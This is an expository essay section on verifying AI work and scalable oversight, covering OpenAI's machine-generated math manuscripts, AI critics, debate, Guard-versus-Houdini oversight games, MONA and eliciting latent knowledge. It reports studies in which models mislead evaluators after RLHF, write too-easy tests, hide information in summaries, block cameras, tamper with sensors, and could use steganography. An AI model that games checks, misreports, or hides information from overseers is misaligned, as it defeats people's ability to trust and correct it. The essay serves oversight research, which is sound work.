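These problems can arise even when the checker is more capable than the system. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weaker system that learns from the scores a stronger judge gives its answers. The scores are meant to teach the system to maximise the true value of its answers, but this works only if the judge can estimate that value at least as well as the system could. The judge's estimate may be worse because the system has information about how it produced the answer that the judge lacks.

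One example is a very large Sudoku with many solutions. A fills in some of the squares, and its answer is good if someone could complete the grid from there. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably differ from A's, and that difference doesn't show whether A's answer is good. If A also reveals its full solution, B only has to check the rows, columns and boxes, which on a grid with 100 rows means 100 of each.

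The next example uses a hash function, O, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. It is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hopeless to reverse. Suppose that an answer y is good if it is the hash of some input that begins with 111, so that

y = O(111x) for some x.

A can choose any x and quickly compute its hash, y, but B has no practical way to tell y from a random string. A can again solve the problem by revealing x.

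In the reverse task, y is good if there is no short x for which y is the hash of 111 followed by x. An honest system could generate a random string. If "short" means 128 bits, the chance that the string is bad is at most 2¹²⁸ / 2²⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A dishonest system could pick a short x, hash 111 followed by x, and submit the result, which would look just as random. B could show that this string is bad if it knew x, but the honest system has no short proof that its string is good. To rule out every possible x, B would have to compute 2¹²⁸ hashes, which would take more than ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ hashes a second.

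Arbital gives a more practical version, in which a system has to produce cat pictures that contain no secret messages. If B can't detect them, it has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score, so the scores give A no incentive to learn the difference.

A commenter on the entry explains that asking for a justification works for the Sudoku example and the first hash example, where a short proof can show that an answer is good. It doesn't work for the reversed hash example or the cat pictures, where a short proof can only show that an answer is bad. The commenter adds that realistic settings will have many arguments on both sides, and asks how a judge could get the negative ones. B might also watch A generate its string from a random source, but according to Arbital, this probably wouldn't help with problems that are not about randomness. Or B might examine A's reasoning, but then it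 would have to understand something about how A works.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking mathematics doesn't require predicting what will happen in the world, so even superhuman work might seem easy to verify. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI tested this on a large scale by publishing 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped its manuscripts into 372 families of related results. On average, a result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

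Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A Lean proof is the kind of justification that resolves the Sudoku problem. The checking program needs no knowledge of the world, and the person running it doesn't need to understand the proof or be capable of finding it.

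Writing a Lean proof of a result can take much less work than finding the result. In September, OpenAI used a model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

Someone has to read the manuscripts that have no Lean proofs to check whether they are correct. When OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February, it said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". In October, it also warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors.

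OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error in one. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the wrong plus or minus sign invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, but Infobae says *Scientific American* reported that experts had detected the error behind the withdrawals.

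The sign error supports Christiano's point that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has found it, since OpenAI could identify the faulty step and publish a note about it. But Wentworth's warning also applies. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) in those first days, and this counts only flaws somebody had noticed. The share with errors could be much higher, because experts had not yet studied most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae, he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean verification.

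If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean proof, and an expert who needed a week to read each one would take more than four years. No expert knows all the fields involved. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found only seven relevant and just one formally verified.

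Some mathematicians did what Christiano recommends and refused to accept what they couldn't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Refusing is fairly safe in mathematics because nobody has to rely on an unproved theorem, though some of the rejected proofs may be correct.

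### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

As with a program and its specification, a person still has to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one they care about. They can do this by reading the theorem's statement and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

The Lean code can also differ from the paper it accompanies, as seems to have happened in the Navier–Stokes work. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two separate proofs. If Hansen is right, the result stands, but no computer has checked the argument that the paper gives to readers who want to learn why it is true.

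A longer manuscript raised the question of what a result means. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who released it in November. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on his blog, Peter Woit of Columbia University writes that the reviews of the main part mostly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. He argues that those claims are misleading. For example, OpenAI described one part as completing the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, but the construction leaves out the Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the release a publicity stunt, and he had only looked quickly at that part. But a Lean check can't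 settle his objection, which concerns what the symbols stand for.

### When checking is enough

Christiano's optimism is best justified when a good answer has a short proof that the checker can follow, or when people can fix the mistakes that get through. Suppose a company receives 1,000 plans from an AI system, 20 of which are harmful, and its reviewers approve all the good ones and catch 95% of the harmful ones, so one harmful plan gets through. If that plan costs £100,000 to fix and each good plan earns £1,000, the company still gains £880,000. If that plan could kill thousands of people, the same reviewers would not be nearly good enough.

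Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a plan's safety depends on the absence of hidden harm, people can't confirm the relevant facts beforehand, and the system can select plans for their ability to pass review. Refusing to approve such a plan protects people only if they can manage without it. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, because another developer will build a dangerous system while they wait for a plan they understand.

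The two disagree less about the hardest cases than their dispute suggests. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, although he expects them to learn a great deal from earlier failures. He also accepts that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't notice the tampering even after studying the AI's proposed actions for a very long time. He adds that some bad actions may have no effects that people can recognise for many years.

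They still disagree about how much AI systems can achieve with plans that people can check before anyone has to rely on plans that people can't check. Christiano has proposed measuring how many hours experts need to find different flaws, which would provide some evidence. If the flaws in AI systems' work take longer to find with each new generation of models, reviewers will have some warning that they are approaching the limit of what they can check.

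## Human judgement with AI help, and training on that judgement

If people can easily confirm a flaw once someone has found it, an evaluator could have a second AI system look for flaws. This is an example of scalable oversight, the attempt to give evaluators enough help to judge work beyond their own ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* traces to 2016, is about making good use of limited human attention. The older definition fits the software company whose reviewers fell behind, and the 2022 one fits the mathematicians who couldn't follow OpenAI's proofs. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented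 case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### Critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's output and lists its faults. The evaluator then checks the listed faults, which usually takes less time than searching the whole output. When OpenAI trained a critic for code in 2024, it paid people to insert bugs into programs and describe them as a good reviewer would. Trainers could then check whether the critic mentioned the inserted bugs.

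How much a critic can tell an evaluator about an output's consequences depends on what the evaluator is missing. A critic that has learned about drug interactions can point out that the grapefruit juice in a patient's breakfast plan interacts with their simvastatin. If the critic sees only `rm *`, it can't tell what is in the folder, but it can ask whether the files are backed up. The example of Anthropic's untested internet connection shows that even a question like this can be valuable.

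Research papers are a harder test, because a critic also has to judge which faults matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One of these researchers complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

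The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, both the copy and the experts noticed that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviews mixed the most serious faults with many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

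These results don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses about AI reviews at another conference, AAAI-26. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but a survey can't show that the reviews they preferred were more often right.

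The human graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. But they were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same problem, and nobody will have that advantage when judging superhuman work.

### Debate

A critic can be wrong, and an evaluator who can't judge the output may not be able to judge the criticism either. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting the first system answer the criticism. The two systems argue until they reach a point that a person can settle.

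Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review:

1. One system writes a large change to a program. The other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first system traces the function line by line and argues that the value is right.
3. The critic picks one line, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code), and claims that the library doesn't do what the trace assumes.
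4. The first system cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge can now look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the change. The debate shows the judge which of thousands of facts to look up, but doesn't establish the answer. If neither system identifies a possible difference between the versions, though, neither will raise the question.

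Debate can in theory let a judge check very long arguments. Suppose a system claims to have done a calculation of about a million steps correctly. The critic says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, 20 rounds leave only one step, which the judge checks.

This works only if the critic can tell which half is wrong. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters ran into what researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But neither can find out which, because that would mean finding a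 factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task to get around this. Their prover, Alice, still splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find the false one. He only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. In the last round, a human judge checks the claim, and Alice's reward is

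A × (z − p),

where p is Bob's probability, z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and A is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither player has any idea which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says "too low", her expected reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

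Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. But if all ten claims were true and Alice knew it, she could say "too low" about any of them and gain 0.1 every time. The full protocol repeats this through several levels and rewards showing that Bob's numbers at one level don't fit those at the next.

The paper proves that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller question and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the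 conclusion wrong every time, and Bob can defeat such an argument even when it is correct.

The stability requirement therefore rules out some true arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain judgements. This is reasonable for a question about a drug, but less so for a long mathematical proof or a program in which one wrong character matters.

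The "comparable" computation can also be large. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096. In the proof, the computation Bob needs grows with the inverse square of the extra reward that a dishonest Alice could still get, so keeping this extra reward below 1/4,096 would multiply his computation by about 17 million. This is an upper bound, and real debates might need far less, but the paper reports no experiments. Its July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

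### Trials with human judges

Even if an honest debater can win in theory, a real judge may still be persuaded by the wrong side. Bowman and colleagues started with a simpler setup than debate, in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering hard questions. The participants did much better than the model alone, and much better than they had without help.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this success. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 75% right, including 75% of those the person doesn't know. Alone, the person gets

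0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%.

With the model's answers they get

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%,

which beats both the person and the model, although nobody has evaluated an argument. With a model that gets 98% right, the same method gives 98.8%, so the person adds less than one percentage point. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) makes the general point that combining judgements helps only if people and AI systems make different mistakes and there is a way to exploit the difference.

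Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In one, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which had answered 75% of them correctly. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In the other experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

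Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than the person, as it would be in oversight of superhuman systems, the combination usually did worse than the system by itself.

Debate has done better than a single adviser in some trials. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports one in which people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after talking to one AI adviser. The difference was clearest among people who already accepted mainstream science. Debate also entrenched mistakes less. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with the adviser and 9.9% with the debate.

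*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the result stated in its title. If that result holds widely, experiments that use a weak model as the judge will underestimate how much debate helps people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses the opposite danger of overestimating that help. The researchers planned to have 400 people judge one debate each. In some of the debates, one side benefits from a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers or technical jargon. The title shows that the researchers consider such biases a serious weakness of debate.

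### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Human trials can't show how debate will work with systems that don't exist yet. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as models get stronger. They had models of different strengths play games in which a "Guard" tries to detect or prevent something a "Houdini" is trying to get away with. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess, taken from a website where people vote on pairs of AI answers. A 400-point gap means the weaker model wins about one vote in eleven.

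They used four games, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini rated 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

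Debate looks best, but the Guard gains very little from listening to it, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Stages can help when the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and every 100 points of general ability are worth 100 points in the game. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the Guard's chance is 50%. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the Guard's chance in each of the two games is 76%, but it has to win both:

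0.76² ≈ 58%.

With three stages it is 0.82³, or about 56%, so adding more stages doesn't always help.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models in them date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also told the Houdinis to cheat, and a model told to cheat may behave differently from one that learned to cheat through training. I take the percentages as evidence about how these games work, not as forecasts.

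### Persuasive and wrong

Debate depends on true arguments being more convincing than false ones, at least when both sides are equally skilled. AI systems have become very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

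The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Relative to the neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI system by 21.3 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

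The AI systems seem to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People could also barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of false claims and the feeling that the persuader had made things up.

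The results are a strong warning against relying on a single AI adviser, and they give debate designers a good reason to limit how much each side can write. But this wasn't a test of debate, because nobody argued the other side, and the policy questions had no answer key. An opponent could have picked out one of the 37 claims and shown it was false.

### Training a system on people's verdicts

Developers also use human judgements to train systems, so an evaluator's mistakes can affect outputs the evaluator never sees. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. The first model therefore learns to produce what people approve of, which may not be what is good for them.

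Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed the difference between seeing a model's outputs and knowing what they would do in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Evaluators had three to ten minutes to check either a model's answer to a question about a long text or a program it had written to solve a set problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the answers and 18.3 for the programs. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

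Those models are old, and evaluators with more time or an AI critic might have caught more of the mistakes. But the later finding by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests the problem remains. If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, rewarding a model for being persuasive does little to favour true claims over false ones.

### Why the top-rated plan disappoints

Even honest mistakes by the evaluator cause trouble when a system picks the output with the highest rating. Let V be a plan's true value, E the evaluator's error and R the rating, so that

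R = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of R is then √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the average rating of the top plan is

3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

The expected value of a plan, given its rating, is

E[V | R] = R × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²) = R / 2,

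where the σs are the standard deviations of V and E. The top-rated plan is therefore worth only about 2.3 on average. The evaluator isn't biased, and is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. But a plan is more likely to come first out of 1,000 if the evaluator has overrated it.

Errors this large are plausible. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, which matches the assumption that V and E vary equally.

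AI help can reduce the loss. If an AI critic halves the standard deviation of the evaluator's error, the top plan's average rating falls to 3.6, but its average value rises to 2.9. With perfect judgement, the evaluator would choose a plan worth 3.24.

With independent, normal errors, choosing from more plans always helps, even though the rating exaggerates the benefit, but rare large errors can change this. Suppose one plan in 200 has a feature that makes the evaluator overrate it by a further 10 points. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans has this feature, and such a plan will almost certainly get the highest rating. Its rating will be more than 11, but on average it will be worth only about 0.8.

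Deliberately searching for errors is even worse. If a system could predict E and chose the plan with the largest error, that plan would get an average rating of 3.24 but be worth 0 on average, the same as a plan picked at random. A system can also exploit the evaluator's errors without intending to. If some odd phrasing happens to earn high ratings during training, the algorithm makes that phrasing more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the evaluator's weakness.

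### Rewarding results, steps or forecasts

Developers can base a system's reward on different things:

- **Observed results.** The system acts, and the evaluator scores what they can see of the consequences. This is outcome supervision.
- **Approved steps.** The evaluator scores each step by whether it looks sound, as a teacher marks the working in a sum. This is process supervision.
- **Forecast results.** The evaluator scores each step by how well they expect things to turn out, before anyone sees what happens.

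Whether an email to an angry customer is good depends on how the customer will react, so a person has to predict that reaction before approving the email. Approving a step in a sum requires no prediction, because the step is either valid or not.

Observed results can teach a system facts that the evaluator doesn't know. The system gave the plan to raise wheat yields with a fungus about a 90% chance of success, but the evaluator gave it 13.5%. If the reward depends on observed results, and the system is right and can try the plan, it will earn a reward in about nine seasons out of ten. If the reward is the evaluator's forecast, the plan earns 0.135, which is less than the system would earn for proposing a fertiliser that the evaluator thinks has a 30% chance of working.

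But an evaluator can score an action's results only after the action has happened, which is too late if it does something irreversible. The evaluator also sees only part of the consequences, so a system might get a higher score by interfering with the instruments that measure the wheat than by growing any.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to discourage plans like this in *MONA* (2025). The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step at time t includes what happens later:

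r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later terms with the evaluator's approval of the current step:

r_t + approval_t.

The evaluator can consider long-term consequences when deciding what to approve, but the system gets no reward for a later result that the evaluator didn't foresee.

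In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because they made the reward easier to earn. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests didn't reinforce the earlier step of writing them, and the model didn't learn to make them too easy.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other settings. In one, a model summarised loan applications and made decisions from its summaries. With ordinary training, it learned to hide in the summaries information that it was supposed to leave out. In the other, a simple agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, but the MONA agent pushed in one.

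These are small settings in which the researchers knew the trick in advance. MONA also doesn't stop a system from fooling the evaluator in a single step, for example with a persuasive false answer. And it limits the system to plans whose value the evaluator can foresee. If an unfamiliar step works for reasons nobody understands, the system gets no credit for discovering it, as with the fungus. People could run a trial of the fungus and use the results in later forecasts, but only if they thought it worth trying.

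### Whether the supervisor can keep up

A better forecaster would make MONA less restrictive, and that forecaster could be a person with AI help. The help would have to improve as fast as the system it supervises. Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, debated in December 2022 whether it would improve that fast.

Alfour imagined a supervising AI that can judge plans whose effects appear within a day. The AI it supervises then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that looks fine for the first day but is disastrous later. The supervisor and the humans approve it.

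Christiano replied that Alfour had given the planner a new ability without explaining why the supervisor didn't get it too. In the arrangement he described, the two are parts of one network and learn from the same data. The planner's training rewards it for plans that people rate highly with the supervisor's help, and the supervisor's training rewards it for accurate answers about what plans would do. For example, if someone asks how turning on a machine would affect a room, the supervisor might give a 30% chance that the temperature will fall. If the planner uses a calculator or runs an experiment, the supervisor gets the result too.

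Alfour accepted much of this but worried that a planner with access to notes, tools and other programs could become part of a larger system, with more and more of the important work happening outside the network that the supervisor can use. Christiano answered that people would judge the planner's actions partly by their effect on any larger system it builds. He also asked why, if the planner couldn't make its successor safe, that problem would be harder than the one people already face with the planner.

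The experiments by Engels and colleagues bear on the first part of this dispute, because the same models played both Guard and Houdini and so had the same general knowledge. In three of the four games, ability as a Guard rose faster with general ability than ability as a Houdini did. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, Houdini ability rose faster despite the shared knowledge. Stronger models in that game were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they weren't better at hiding a working one. So an attacker doesn't always gain more from general ability, but sharing a network doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will keep up.

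Christiano's arrangement also needs someone to score the supervisor's answers. People can check answers about effects that appear within a day by waiting, but they have to judge answers about effects that take five years with the supervisor's own help, and a mistake they share with the supervisor could go uncorrected for all that time. Christiano was most concerned that a planner might understand consequences of its plan that the supervisor's answers leave out.

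## Asking the system what it expects to happen

A year before his debate with Alfour, Christiano had worked on planners that understand more about their plans than the evaluator learns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how people could get such a system to report truthfully what it expects when they can't check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not state. Researchers call the problem of eliciting it ELK.

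### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it, so an AI system does. One part of this system, the predictor, takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries out many sequences in this way and carries out the one whose predicted video people rate highest. (A model that has learned to imitate their ratings can do most of the watching.)

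The owner can follow some sequences, such as one that closes a door. Others might consist of thousands of small motor movements, and the owner can judge those only by the video. Suppose one such video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. The sequence may have kept a thief out. It may instead have let the thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or slid a photograph in front of the lens while the thief took the diamond. Using the photograph is sensor tampering, which makes a measurement look good without making the thing it measures good.

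In the notation for `rm *`, y is the sequence of actions, and the consequence o includes both the later video, v, and the diamond's location, d. The SmartVault's owner can read all of y and see an accurate prediction of v, and still not know d. Someone about to run `rm *` could look in the folder first, but the owner has to look through a camera that the plan can alter.

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough planner might fool all the cameras at once. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

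They would rather ask the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one, it has presumably worked out that there is a photograph in front of the lens. People could then ask it whether the camera is showing what is really in the room. If it gave an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

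### Two reporters with the same training record

To get such answers, developers could add a reporter to the predictor, an extra piece of network that takes in the predictor's internal calculations and a question, and outputs an answer. They could train it on cases people understand, such as videos from a weak system whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They would hope that it also answers correctly when people don't know what happened.

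Let z be the predictor's internal state and v̂ the video it predicts. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator computes T(z). It finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator computes H(y, v̂), which is what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" for five plans.

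| What the plan does | What the camera shows | Can people tell what happened? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the door before the thief arrives | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the door to the thief | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| Tapes a crooked photograph over the lens while the thief takes the diamond | A crooked photograph | Yes | No | No |
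| Feeds the camera a perfect stored picture while the thief takes the diamond | The diamond | No | No | Yes |
| Drops the diamond into a hidden safe under the vault's floor | An empty pedestal | No | Yes | No |

Only the first three plans can appear in the training data, because nobody can reliably label the others. On those three, T(z) and H(y, v̂) both equal the label, so both reporters fit the data perfectly and training doesn't favor either one. But an owner who relied on the human simulator would approve the plan in which a stored picture hides the theft and reject the plan with the hidden safe.

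Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches only 9,900 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000. Training on human ratings has a similar weakness, because it also rewards answers that match what people believe.

A chatbot could also be a human simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a language model that gives whatever answer the questioner is most likely to believe, including "Yes" when asked whether it is now completely honest.

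### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for a possible case in which that training would still produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the proposal.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software faults that a person could think of. The operator uses one of them. The observer checks for three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a person who checks for all hundred faults would match every label, and it would still be wrong about a plan that exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

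People could learn such facts with the help of AI critics and debaters. Christiano and colleagues argue that this might not be enough even if those methods worked perfectly. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, may be a less expensive way to learn how the world behaves than any process that produces explanations people can follow. For example, training a system to explain why a protein folds as it does could cost much more than training one only to predict its shape. This counterexample depends on their requirement that a solution add little to the cost of training, so a developer who could spend several times as much might avoid it.

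Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Suppose such a model takes 10 million parameters, whatever the predictor is like. If translating from the predictor's terms takes 1 million, the penalty favours the direct translator. If the predictor describes everything atom by atom and translating takes 50 million, the same penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think penalising computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found ways this could fail too, but couldn't rule out that well-chosen training data would make it work.

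In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which did this work, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win if it handled every counterexample already published, even if the judges then found a new one.

A prize-winning proposal by Sam Marks would penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen showing a film of the diamond goes up in front of the camera. This takes one second in the first theft and half as long in each later one, until in the tenth it takes about two thousandths of a second and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way, but a human simulator would switch from "stolen"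 to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change a lot.

Many other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second AI system, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers should help less because they leave out what really happened. But a reporter could also use steganography, hiding information for the second system in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Some of the winning proposals made steganography harder, and the judges then described subtler forms of it.

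*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it how good each one is, and then ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This might produce a direct translator, or it might produce a simulator of an exceptionally careful person whom the best plans could still fool.

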